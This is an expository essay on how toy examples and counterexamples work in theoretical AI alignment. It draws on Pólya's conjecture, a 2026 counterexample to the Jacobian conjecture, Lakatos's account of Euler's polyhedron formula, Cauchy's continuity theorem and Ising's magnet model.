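# Toy examples and counterexamples in theoretical AI alignment

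## What a small example can and cannot show

Theoretical AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that uses argument, definitions and proofs, more than experiments on large models, to work out how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some of the systems it studies do not exist yet, so nobody can test them. Waiting to test them may be dangerous, because a capable system with the wrong aim could do lasting harm before anyone corrected it. Tests on existing systems provide only limited evidence. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a model can do well by the measure used in training and still act unsafely in a different setting, for instance when its inputs change or human oversight fails.

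Theorists spend much of their time on made-up cases, such as a machine with an off switch, a diamond in a guarded vault, or a neural network with random weights. These cases are far simpler than any AI system in use, and it is often unclear when a conclusion about them applies to real systems.

### Toy examples and counterexamples

A toy example, or toy model, is a deliberately simplified case, small enough to work out completely. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) lists three features of toy models: they idealise heavily, contain only a few causal factors, and represent some phenomenon outside themselves. Idealising can mean leaving things out, as when a model of a pendulum ignores the pendulum's colour, or distorting them on purpose, as when an economist assumes perfectly rational agents. Either way, the model is literally false of the thing it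 represents, so drawing a conclusion about the world from it requires a further argument.

In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu points out that a machine learning researcher can simplify the network and the data it learns from independently. A full-size language model learning an artificial puzzle is a toy model in Liu's sense, and so is a small network fitted to messy real data. The term excludes only complex networks trained on complex data, which are the norm in commercial AI.

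A counterexample is a case in which a general claim, definition or proposed method fails. Many counterexamples are toy examples, since small cases are easier to check.

Researchers put small cases to four different uses:

1. to refute a general claim, with one case where it fails;
2. to show that something is possible, with one case where it happens;
3. to suggest a mechanism or a definition that might hold more widely;
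4. to serve as the first case of a method that its inventors mean to extend to harder ones.

Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is a standard example of showing that something is possible. Agents of two colours start at random places on a grid. An agent moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid has separated into blocks of one colour, even if every agent would have preferred a mixed city. Reutlinger and colleagues take the model to show that segregation does not have to come from racist attitudes. Showing that something is possible is thus close to refuting a claim, because the model is a counterexample to the view that segregation requires racism.

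In 2000, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko published a model of a mechanism that might explain how incomes are distributed. Its agents have no properties except money. The model picks two of them at random, pools their money, gives a random fraction of the pool to one and the rest to the other, and repeats. This crude rule reproduces important features of the income distribution in many real economies. A later model, which let agents keep part of their money out of the pool as savings, matched the income data better.

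Researchers can also use a toy model to develop a method for larger models. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter on toy models in neuroscience, gives an example. Researchers often silence part of a network to find out what that part does. One group built a network with a single hidden neuron and showed that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture even in a network that small. They proposed silencing combinations of parts instead, worked out how to do it on the tiny network, and later applied the method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

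### One case against "all"

Refutation is the most secure of the four uses. A single A that is not B disproves the claim that every A is B. Examples of As that are B don't prove the claim, however many there are, unless they include every A or an argument covers the rest.

The summer of 2026 brought a striking refutation of this kind. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that take several complex numbers to equally many others by means of polynomials. As Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states it, the conjecture covers every such map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. (The determinant records how a map stretches space around each point; if it is not zero, the map is reversible close to that point.) Every map of this sort, according to the conjecture, is reversible as a whole, and the inverse is again made of polynomials.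 In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a map in three variables, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 with finding it. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points, (1, −3/2, 13/2), (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4), all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which cannot happen with a reversible map. A patient school pupil can check this by substitution. Kurmann (2026) covered the result in a German press report headlined *KI widerlegt 87 Jahre alte Mathe-Vermutung, mit einem einzigen Gegenbeispiel* ("AI refutes 87-year-old maths conjecture, with a single counterexample").

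The three-variable map that refutes the conjecture does not by itself settle the two-variable version. After a counterexample, researchers still have to decide whether to give up the claim, restrict it or change its terms. The philosopher Imre Lakatos named these responses.

### Pólya's conjecture

The other half of the asymmetry is that favourable cases do not add up to a proof. People can easily forget this even if they readily accept it. George Pólya's 1919 conjecture shows how badly favourable cases can mislead.

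Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Twelve is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three prime factors and scores −1. The number 1 has none, and zero is even, so it scores +1. L is the running total of these scores, starting with the number 1. The first ten steps are below.

| Number | Prime factors | Score | Running total L |
|---|---|---|---|
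| 1 | none | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | +1 | 0 |

Pólya conjectured that from 2 onwards the total never rises above zero. According to daviddarling.info's *Pólya's conjecture*, many mathematicians assumed that this was probably true after people had checked it up to one million. Checking further would have made them more confident. Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, followed the total up to a billion. It touches zero for the ninth time at 586, then stays below zero for more than 906 million consecutive numbers. It returns to zero at 906,150,256 and reaches +1 at 906,150,257.

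Mathematicians knew that Pólya's conjecture was false before they had a specific counterexample. According to MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture*, Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 using Ingham's 1942 method, Lehman found the first explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, in 1960, and Tanaka found the smallest one in 1980.

Random sampling would have been a weak safeguard. Every failure up to a billion lies in a single stretch of fewer than 338,000 numbers. A test of a thousand random numbers below a billion would miss that stretch about 70% of the time.

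Tanaka's paper also helps explain why the small numbers mislead. Tanaka had proved that the total crosses the curve −0.685√*x* infinitely often, so the total swings around a sinking curve. Pólya's claim fails only when an upward swing exceeds the curve's depth below zero. Near 906 million, the curve is at about −20,600, and the first swing to pass zero carries the total to a peak of 829. Ten million more checks among smaller numbers would have found no counterexample.

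### When a small case is representative

A toy example is representative when the features that produce its result are also present in the cases one wants to know about. The numbers below 906 million are not representative for Pólya's question, because no upward swing among them is large enough to decide it. They may still be representative for some other question about prime factors. Whether a toy example is a good guide therefore depends on the question, and its size and apparent realism are not enough to tell.

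As *the pea the mouse and the llm* concedes, many treatments that succeed in mice fail in people. The essay defends mouse studies because they allow controlled intervention, which lets researchers see causes at work before complexity hides them, and it argues that machine learning should treat its own toy problems in the same spirit. This is a reasonable case for studying mice, but it does not show whether a mouse and a patient share the biology relevant to a particular drug.

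How closely a toy example must resemble real systems depends on what it is used to show. A counterexample to a universal claim need not be representative: 906,150,257 is a very atypical number, but it still refutes Pólya's conjecture. An example that shows only that something is possible needs almost as little resemblance, provided nobody treats "possible in a gridworld" as "likely in the real world". Resemblance matters more when the example is used to support a mechanism or a method, because neither will work in a large system that lacks the features behind the toy result.

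A method's failure in a toy model falls somewhere in between, and such failures come up constantly in alignment theory. The Transmitter argues that if a method of analysis fails in a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would disappear at scale. This argument is convincing when the toy case is an easier version of the real one, with only some of its obstacles. It is weaker when the large system contains something helpful that the small one lacks. The essay also notes that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the way successive layers of deep vision networks seem to pick out edges, then shapes, then whole objects. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, rejects a proposed method on paper once it sees any plausible way for the method to fail. ARC accepts that it may therefore completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models.

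Liu reports a common complaint that results from toy models in AI may not transfer to a real model, or may transfer "for entirely different reasons". Liu suggests building a series of intermediate setups between the toy and the real system, changing one feature at a time. In one project, a diffusion model, a type of image generator, behaved oddly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the behaviour with a simple network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same, and the measurement devised for the toy did not work on the real model. Liu advised keeping the full network and cutting the data to ten pictures, one per class. If the behaviour changes from one setup to the next, the researcher learns which feature was responsible. This method requires a real system to connect the toy to.

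### Models with and without a theory behind them

Reutlinger and colleagues argue that the kind of understanding a toy model can give depends on whether it is *embedded* in a well-confirmed theory. A model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. Assuming nothing else exists, Newton's laws imply that the planet's orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The assumption is false, but an astronomer can use the same laws to add the other planets and the moons and compute a better orbit. The theory therefore justifies treating the simple model as approximately true, and the model explains how the planet *actually* moves.

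Other toy models are *autonomous*, meaning that they are not based on a confirmed theory. Schelling's grid, for example, leaves out income and education and assumes that every agent can move at any time. No established theory of cities predicts how adding these factors or restricting movement would change the result, if at all. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the grid explains how segregation could *possibly* arise, but that neither the model nor the available evidence identifies the actual cause of segregation in, say, Detroit. They claim that some important autonomous models have this limit, not that all of them do.

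A modest version of Schelling's result seems true of real cities, namely that a city is susceptible to segregation where its residents have even a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. But this susceptibility does not explain why a particular city is segregated, since the cause may be something else, such as discriminatory policy.

Adding realism does not always help either. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, whose ages, family circumstances and work histories came from demographic data. The model is much more realistic than Schelling's grid, but it is too complicated for anyone to hold in mind, so it does not provide the understanding that people wanted from a toy model.

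Most examples in alignment theory are autonomous, because there is no well-confirmed theory of how a trained network generalises beyond its training, or of how it comes to pursue one aim rather than another. AISI's agenda includes research towards a theory of generalisation, and ARC is trying to produce formal explanations of what networks do, which suggests how much is still missing. Consciousness research is in a similar position, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) borrows the same distinction for it.

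Rigorous mathematics does not change this. Alignment theorists often prove theorems using game theory, probability or the theory of computation. But the income model borrowed its mathematics from the physics of gases, and Reutlinger and colleagues still class it as autonomous, because nobody has confirmed that physics as a theory of trade. Similarly, a theorem about an idealised agent establishes what follows from the assumptions about the agent, but not whether a given AI system satisfies them. The economists could at least compare their revised model with income data. Alignment theorists have no such data for a system that nobody has built, so they need other grounds for thinking that the small case is representative.

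## Euler's formula for polyhedra: how counterexamples remade a theorem

Geometers spent much of the nineteenth century arguing over a few awkward solids that contradicted a formula most of them believed. A polyhedron, roughly, is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. If V is the number of its vertices (corners), E the number of its edges and F the number of its faces, the formula is

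V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid on a square base has 5 vertices, 8 edges and 5 faces, which also gives 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750 and checked it on prisms, pyramids and other solids. He admitted that he had no strict proof, but thought that so many successful cases left no room for doubt. Pólya's conjecture shows that such confidence can be misplaced, and Euler's formula also turned out to be false for some solids that fit the usual definition of a polyhedron.

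The best-known account of what followed is a dialogue, *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) and its three further instalments. In it, a teacher and a class of well-read pupils, named after Greek letters, argue about the formula. Footnotes tie many of their positions to real mathematicians. Lakatos wanted to show that mathematics grows by revision as well as by accumulating established theorems. Mathematicians guess, try to prove the guess, find cases that refute it, and use those cases to improve both the guess and the proof.

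### Cauchy's proof

Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof of the formula in 1811. The teacher in the dialogue presents a slightly modernised version, in which the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Edges may bend, but the numbers of vertices and edges stay the same, and there is one face fewer. The solid therefore satisfies the formula exactly when V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, the network has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces.
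2. Draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F does not change. The cube's five squares become ten triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Removing a triangle takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a vertex. Neither changes V − E + F. At the end a single triangle remains, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

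The total was therefore 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

Many mathematicians thought this settled the matter. As late as 1890 Ernest de Jonquières wrote that all indecision should have ended in 1811. For Lakatos, a proof instead breaks a claim into smaller ones, or *lemmas*, which critics can challenge along with the original claim. Cauchy's proof has three lemmas: any polyhedron can be stretched flat once it has lost a face, every diagonal creates a new face, and triangles can be removed in only two ways.

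The third lemma fails for the cube. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flat network removes one face but no edges or vertices, so the total drops from 1 to 0. The cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample because it refutes a step in the proof, whereas a *global* counterexample refutes the conjecture itself.

The teacher repairs the step by removing triangles only from the boundary. In a bad order, though, a boundary triangle may still become the only link between two others, and removing it takes away two edges and no vertex, which raises the total by 1. The teacher finally claims only that some order leaves the total unchanged. Cauchy had thought this too obvious to need a proof, and according to Lakatos nobody proposed one until 1941.

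### Solids that break the formula

Repairing the third step does nothing for the following solids, which contradict the formula itself.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow cube (a cube with a cube-shaped cavity) | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing only a vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
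| Kepler's star polyhedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Crested cube (a small cube standing on a larger one) | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A tetrahedron is a pyramid with four triangular faces. The star polyhedron, which Johannes Kepler described in 1619, has twelve five-pointed stars as its faces. The stars pass through one another, and the places where they cross don't count as edges or vertices.

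Some of these solids exist in nature. Simon Lhuilier got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw crystals enclosed in other crystals. He published it in 1812–13, along with the picture frame and the crested cube. Johann Hessel rediscovered the hollow cube in 1832 after seeing cubes of lead sulphide inside clear calcium fluoride. Hessel also found the joined tetrahedra, which Lhuilier had missed.

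### Four ways to answer a counterexample

When the hollow cube appears, the pupil Gamma wants to scrap both the formula and the proof and start again. Lakatos calls this *surrender*. It is logically correct and stops anyone from defending an error, but it also discards a regularity that holds for every prism and pyramid, and a proof that evidently works for many solids. The teacher compares the proof to the voyage of Columbus, who failed to reach India but found something else.

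Delta would rather discard the hollow cube. Delta defines a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each satisfies the formula. This is *monster-barring*, which means saving a claim by redefining its terms to exclude a counterexample. The joined tetrahedra form one connected surface, so Delta must add that exactly two polygons meet at every edge, and that it is possible to walk from any polygon to any other without passing through a vertex. To exclude the picture frame, Delta adds that every point in space must lie on at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Any plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts the frame in two polygons.

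Real mathematicians proposed these definitions. August Möbius used the rule about edges and vertices in 1865, and de Jonquières used the rule about planes in 1890 to exclude Lhuilier's frame. Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, but a footnote shows that Richard Baltzer had seriously suggested the same thing. Ludwig Schläfli had already said that Kepler's star was not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula.

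Downing notes in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, a guide to the dialogue, that monster-barring makes definitions more precise. Some of this precision lasts. Delta's redefinition of polyhedra as surfaces rather than solids later became standard, because the proof works on surfaces. But each new definition deals only with the latest monster, and nobody can be sure that it will exclude the next. The theorem still refers to "all polyhedra", which hides how much its meaning has changed. Alignment theorists have repeatedly redefined "optimiser" after awkward examples, and they run the same risk.

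*Exception-barring* is a more open retreat that restricts the claim to a domain believed to be safe. Beta first says that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, which excludes the hollow cube and the picture frame. The teacher then brings up the joined tetrahedra, and Beta has to exclude "multiple structure" as well. Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, were equally confident that their list of exceptions was complete, but about twenty years later Hessel found the joined tetrahedra.

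Beta then stops listing exceptions and restricts the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This claim is much safer, but it leaves out many solids that satisfy the formula. A cube with a shallow pyramid-shaped dent in one face is not convex, but it has 9 vertices, 16 edges and 9 faces, and 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. Cauchy's steps work on it unchanged. Beta chose the restriction without looking at the proof, so it does not explain why the formula holds for the dented cube and fails for the picture frame.

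Rho tries to keep the formula without redefining "polyhedron" or excluding the monster. Each of the twelve stars on Kepler's solid shows five triangular points on the outside. If these triangles are counted as the faces, the solid has 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Lakatos calls this *monster-adjustment*. De Jonquières argued this way, and Louis Poinsot seems to have been converted. In 1809 Poinsot pointed out that the star violates the formula, but in 1858, after reducing all polyhedra to triangular ones, he wrote that the formula holds for star polyhedra too.

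Rho's count is correct, and it usefully shows that the same shape satisfies the formula under another description. But the first description is not wrong. Kepler had a good reason to treat the faces as stars, because the triangles lie in groups of five, each group in a single plane, and the solid is perfectly regular when its faces are twelve equal stars. Under that description it is still a counterexample.

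### Making the broken step a condition

The teacher's own method starts with finding which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. The picture frame breaks the first step. It will not stretch flat after losing a face, because a rubber frame inflates into a ring, not a ball. The teacher therefore calls a polyhedron *simple* if it stretches flat after losing a face, and restates the theorem as V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron. This method, *lemma incorporation*, turns the failed step into a condition of the theorem. The condition also excludes the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the star, without anyone having to list them.

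The crested cube then refutes the improved theorem. It can be inflated into a ball, so it is simple, but its total is 3. This time the second step fails. The small cube stands in the middle of the large cube's top face, leaving a ring, and a single cut across a ring does not divide it in two, so the diagonal adds an edge but no face.

Beta assumes that the theorem now needs triangular faces, which would exclude the ring-shaped face but also the ordinary cube. The assumption that failed is narrower: that a diagonal always cuts a face into two pieces. The teacher calls faces with this property *simply-connected* and arrives at a second version of the theorem: a simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply-connected has V − E + F = 2. Unlike the restriction to convex solids, this version covers the dented cube, and a reader can trace each condition to the step of the proof that uses it. Researchers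 on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, did something similar when they required arguments to be stable.

The method can go wrong by adding too many conditions. The original third lemma said that removing *any* triangle takes away either one edge or two edges and a vertex. If the teacher had responded to the jigsaw example by making this lemma a condition of the theorem, the theorem would have applied only to the tetrahedron. When a counterexample is merely local, it is better to replace the lemma with one that the example does not refute.

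Lemma incorporation does not bring certainty either. The cylinder has three faces (top, bottom and side), two circular edges and no vertices. It is simple, because it stretches flat once its bottom is removed. A diagonal joins two vertices, so a cylinder has no diagonals, and the statement that every diagonal cuts a face in two is vacuously true. The cylinder meets both conditions as worded, but its total is 1 instead of 2. Alpha, who had ridiculed Delta's endless definitions, now protests that the proof obviously took the existence of diagonals for granted. Gamma would simply state that assumption openly and add it to the theorem. But the source of the extra condition matters. Another pupil remarks that requiring at least 17 edges would also exclude the cylinder, but that requirement has nothing to do with the proof.

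Different proofs also require different conditions. Gergonne's proof relies on viewing the polyhedron through one transparent face, so it requires a face from which the whole interior is visible. Adrien-Marie Legendre's proof projects the faces onto a surrounding sphere, so it requires a central point from which their images do not overlap. The proofs therefore cover different classes of solids, with Cauchy's covering the most, although textbooks described them as proofs of the same theorem.

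### How the failures became values of a new quantity

A shape with curved edges and bent faces can still meet the condition "stretches flat after losing a face". One example is a globe with a political map drawn on it, where the countries are faces and the borders are edges. Euler's formula holds for this globe as long as no country forms a ring around another, though nobody in 1750 would have called it a polyhedron. August Crelle noticed in the 1820s that the proof works for bent faces, and in the 1860s Arthur Cayley, Johann Listing and Camille Jordan saw that it also works for curved edges.

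Lakatos calls the widening of a term's meaning *concept stretching*, and near the end of the dialogue he uses it to defend Delta. Euler and his contemporaries were thinking of convex solids and a few slightly dented ones, and the formula was true for those. Legendre's definition, a solid bounded by flat faces, also covered much stranger objects, which the critics used as counterexamples. On this view the critics stretched the concept, and Delta kept redefining it only to preserve its original meaning. The critics still helped mathematics, because without their examples nobody would have had a reason to ask what Cauchy's proof assumes.

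The biggest advance came from no longer treating 2 as the correct value of V − E + F. Zeta reminds the class that their original question was how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron, and answers it by gluing solids together.

Take two ordinary polyhedra. Each has a total of 2, which makes 4 together. Glue a face of one to a matching face of the other. Around the join, vertices and edges merge in equal numbers, so those losses cancel, and the two glued faces disappear inside. The new solid has a total of 4 − 2 = 2, as it should, since it still inflates into a ball. Now take two pieces shaped like half a picture frame and glue them together at both ends. Four faces disappear, and the total is 4 − 4 = 0, which is the value for the picture frame. Gluing on another half-frame in the same way makes a second hole and brings the total to −2. Every further hole lowers it by 2, so a surface with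 *g* holes has

V − E + F = 2 − 2*g*,

provided that none of its faces is a ring. Lakatos credits this derivation to a paper of 1891.

The picture frame is now an ordinary case with *g* = 1. Even Kepler's star fits if we treat it as twelve star-shaped faces joined along thirty edges and ignore the places where the faces cross. Its total is then −6, the value for a surface with four holes. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each with a total of 2. Adding an edge across the ring-shaped face of the crested cube turns the ring into an ordinary face and lowers the total from 3 to 2.

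The new formula also shows that a solid can satisfy Euler's original formula only because two departures from it cancel. A picture frame without mitred corners has one ring-shaped face at the front and another at the back. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, so its total is 2, and in a table of solids it would count as evidence for Euler's original claim. But the hole lowers the total by 2, and the two ring-shaped faces together raise it by 2.

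Lhuilier had nearly reached the general result in 1812–13. He started from 2, added 2 for each cavity, subtracted 2 for each tunnel, and added 1 for each polygon lying inside a face. He guessed this rule from his exceptions, and it gives the right totals for his own examples. It fails when a cavity is ring-shaped, and it is unclear how many tunnels to count when they branch. Zeta's argument shows why a hole changes the total, so it is easier to see where the argument applies.

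Topologists now call V − E + F the *Euler characteristic*. They have extended it to shapes of any dimension, and bending or stretching a shape does not change it. It also accounts for the joined tetrahedra, which Zeta's formula does not cover. One adds the values for the two tetrahedra and subtracts the value for the part they share. The shared part has a value of 1 whether it is a single vertex or an edge with its two endpoints (2 − 1), so both pairs have 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

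### Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions

A second case from Lakatos comes from calculus, and the logician Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, finds it a somewhat clearer illustration of the method. In 1821 Cauchy stated that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite total at every point, the total is itself a continuous function, meaning roughly that its graph has no jumps. Joseph Fourier's 1807 memoir on heat already contained a series that contradicts this:

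sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − ¼ sin 4*x* + …

Each term is a smooth wave, but the sum is a sawtooth. Between −π and π it equals *x*/2, so it climbs towards π/2 as *x* approaches π. Then it drops abruptly to −π/2 and starts climbing again.

Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that Cauchy's theorem had exceptions such as this one. He then confined himself to power series (sums of multiples of 1, *x*, *x*² and so on), for which he could prove definite results. This exception-barring left open what was wrong with Cauchy's argument. Philipp Seidel found the mistake in 1847 by going through the proof again.

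Let *f* be the total and *s*ₙ the sum of the first *n* terms. To prove that *f* is continuous at *x*, one has to show that *f*(*y*) is close to *f*(*x*) whenever *y* is close enough to *x*. In modern notation, the proof splits the difference into three parts:

|*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ |*f*(*y*) − *s*ₙ(*y*)| + |*s*ₙ(*y*) − *s*ₙ(*x*)| + |*s*ₙ(*x*) − *f*(*x*)|

The last part is small if *n* is large enough, because the series converges at *x*. With *n* fixed, the middle part is small when *y* is near *x*, because *s*ₙ is continuous. The first part is small if *n* is large enough for *y*. But the proof has to work for every *y* near *x*, and how large *n* must be may depend on *y*. For Fourier's series, the closer *y* gets to π, the more terms it takes to come near the total, and no single *n* is enough for every *y* near π.

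Cauchy had tacitly assumed that, for any desired accuracy, the same number of terms *n* is enough at every point. Seidel stated this assumption as a condition, now known as *uniform convergence*. With this condition the theorem is true, and Fourier's series no longer contradicts it, because that series converges but not uniformly. The physicist George Stokes discovered uniform convergence independently, and it proved necessary for rigorous proofs of other basic theorems, including some about when a limit and an integral can be exchanged. Abel had avoided the counterexample by restricting the theorem to power series, but that restriction could not have led to the discovery of uniform convergence.

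### Objections to Lakatos

The dialogue simplifies history. Its characters answer every counterexample immediately, whereas real mathematicians overlooked Lhuilier's exceptions for decades. Crelle published a "proof" for all polyhedra in 1826–27, and Hessel learned of Lhuilier's paper only after submitting his own. Lakatos concedes in a footnote that the defence of Delta is historically false, and jokes that actual history is often a caricature of its rational reconstructions. Kepler had described star polyhedra long before Euler, and Cauchy knew about them when he stated the formula for every polyhedron.

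Historians have also questioned the order of events in the second case. Feferman reports that the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness thought Cauchy's theorem was meant to cast doubt on Fourier's work. If so, the counterexample came first, and the theorem was an attempt to discredit it. Lakatos later proposed that Cauchy had been thinking in terms of infinitely small quantities, and that the theorem, read this way, had been correct all along. Feferman objects that this reading depends on Abraham Robinson's much later theory of such quantities, which uses logical distinctions foreign to the mathematics of Cauchy's time. Robinson, interpreting the theorem slightly differently, had found that it still needed an extra assumption such as uniform convergence.

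These criticisms of Lakatos as a historian are serious, but they matter less to his comparison of the possible responses to a counterexample. Anyone can check which step of Cauchy's proof fails for the picture frame, and the footnotes show that mathematicians did resort to monster-barring and the other responses. But the history gives no reason to expect that a counterexample will usually lead to a better theorem, since in both cases the counterexamples were available for decades before anyone made good use of them.

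Feferman also complains that the account covers too little of mathematics. Group theory and linear algebra arose because mathematicians wanted concepts that would organise a large body of results, not because someone had refuted a faulty proof. Mathematicians came to accept imaginary numbers without any particular counterexample compelling them to. Lakatos's conjectures also all have the form "every A is B", whereas mathematicians also prove that something exists, or establish single facts, such as that 641 divides 2³² + 1. Lakatos partly anticipates this objection, since the teacher in his dialogue admits that proofs may not improve the conjecture in mature theories and claims only that they do in young, growing ones. Feferman replies that, if so, criticism at some point stops improving a proof, which fits badly with the picture of endless guessing.

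According to Feferman, ordinary logic can describe the same episodes. A proof that every A is B shows that A implies certain lemmas, which together imply B. A global counterexample shows that one of the lemmas is false or missing, and the repaired theorem adds the required lemma to A. This is a fair description of the finished repair, but it does not tell a researcher how to find the missing lemma. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) gives formal versions of monster-barring, exception-barring and lemma incorporation.

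George Pólya, who had suggested Euler's formula to Lakatos as a case study, told Feferman that Lakatos's method was simply advice he had published with Gábor Szegő in 1925. The advice was to work alternately on proving and disproving a claim, to try a weaker claim when the proof fails, and to try to refute a stronger one when no counterexample turns up. This covers much of the dialogue, but it applies to a clearly stated assertion, and the pupils could not agree on what a polyhedron was.

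The clarity of a theory's terms may therefore be a better guide than its age to whether Lakatos's account applies. Feferman points out that criticism of proofs in number theory has never turned into criticism of the basic concepts of number. Pólya's conjecture fails at 906,150,257, and nobody could have saved it by denying that this is a whole number. The main terms of alignment theory, such as "agent" and "goal", are more like "polyhedron", so a counterexample to a claim about agents can easily lead to an argument about what an agent is.

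Stretching a term can also make refutation too easy. The pupil Kappa observes that two two-pound articles delivered in a one-pound box weigh five pounds, so two and two make five if "and" is used loosely enough. Lakatos has another pupil, Pi, distinguish counterexamples that an extended proof can explain from those that depend only on arbitrarily widening a word. The picture frame was at first hard to tell from a trick with the word "polyhedron". Zeta's gluing argument removed that doubt by building the frame from ordinary solids and showing why its total must be 0.

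## The Ising chain and the perceptron: correct results read too widely

Small cases helped to correct overly broad claims by Euler and Cauchy, but they can also lead to such claims. In 1924 the physicist Ernst Ising proved that a one-dimensional model of a magnet cannot stay magnetised, and wrongly inferred that a three-dimensional one cannot either. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of neural network cannot recognise certain patterns, and many readers wrongly took the result to apply to neural networks in general.

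### Ising's chain

A piece of iron can stay magnetised without an outside field, but only below a certain temperature. Pierre Weiss explained this in 1907 by assuming that each elementary magnet in the iron responds to the average magnetisation of the whole. In 1920 Wilhelm Lenz suggested that the elementary magnets in a crystal can point in only two opposite directions, and that their energy depends on how their neighbours point. Ising, Lenz's doctoral student, took up this idea and assumed that only close neighbours affect one another.

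The simplest Ising model is a row of N sites, each with a "spin" that points in one of two directions, written +1 and −1. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. The probability of an arrangement with total energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so arrangements with many disagreements are rare at low temperatures. The question is whether most spins in a very long row point the same way without an outside field.

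Ising calculated the answer exactly. In the notation of de Oliveira (2025), in *Origins of the Ising model*, the average magnetisation per spin is

m = sinh *h* / √(sinh² *h* + e^(−4J/kT)),

where *h* is proportional to the outside field. Without a field, *h* and sinh *h* are both zero, so m is zero at every temperature above absolute zero.

A shorter argument shows why. Start with every spin pointing up, pick a place in the row, and turn over all the spins to the right of it. Only one pair of neighbours now disagrees, and its energy has risen from −J to +J, so the boundary costs 2J wherever it is. But it can sit in about N different places. At a given temperature a system settles where its free energy is lowest, which is its energy minus T times its entropy, and the entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements. One boundary therefore changes the free energy by

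2J − kT ln N.

At any temperature above zero, the free-energy change from adding a boundary becomes negative once the number of spins, N, is larger than e^(2J/kT). Boundaries then appear spontaneously, and the chain breaks up into blocks of up and down spins that cancel out.

This is easy to miss in a short chain. When kT is J/5, the blocks are on average about 22,000 spins long, so a simulation of a thousand spins would show perfect alignment about 96% of the time. As with Pólya's conjecture, someone who checked only small cases would draw the wrong conclusion.

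### The step to three dimensions

Lenz had wanted to explain real, three-dimensional magnets. Ising admitted in the thesis that a three-dimensional model might have the stability that the chain lacks, but nobody knew how to count its arrangements. Ising therefore approximated the solid as a bundle of *n* parallel chains and assumed that they all had the same arrangement, because differences between adjacent chains would raise the energy. This approximation, which *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Thomas Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017) reproduces, again gives zero magnetisation without a field.

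But such a bundle is still a chain with thicker links. A boundary across it adds 2J*n* of energy and changes the free energy by 2J*n* − kT ln N. If the thickness *n* stays fixed while the length N grows, the kT ln N term eventually becomes larger than 2J*n*. In a cube, however, *n* is about N², and 2JN² is far larger than kT ln N. By holding the thickness fixed, the approximation assumed the one-dimensional result.

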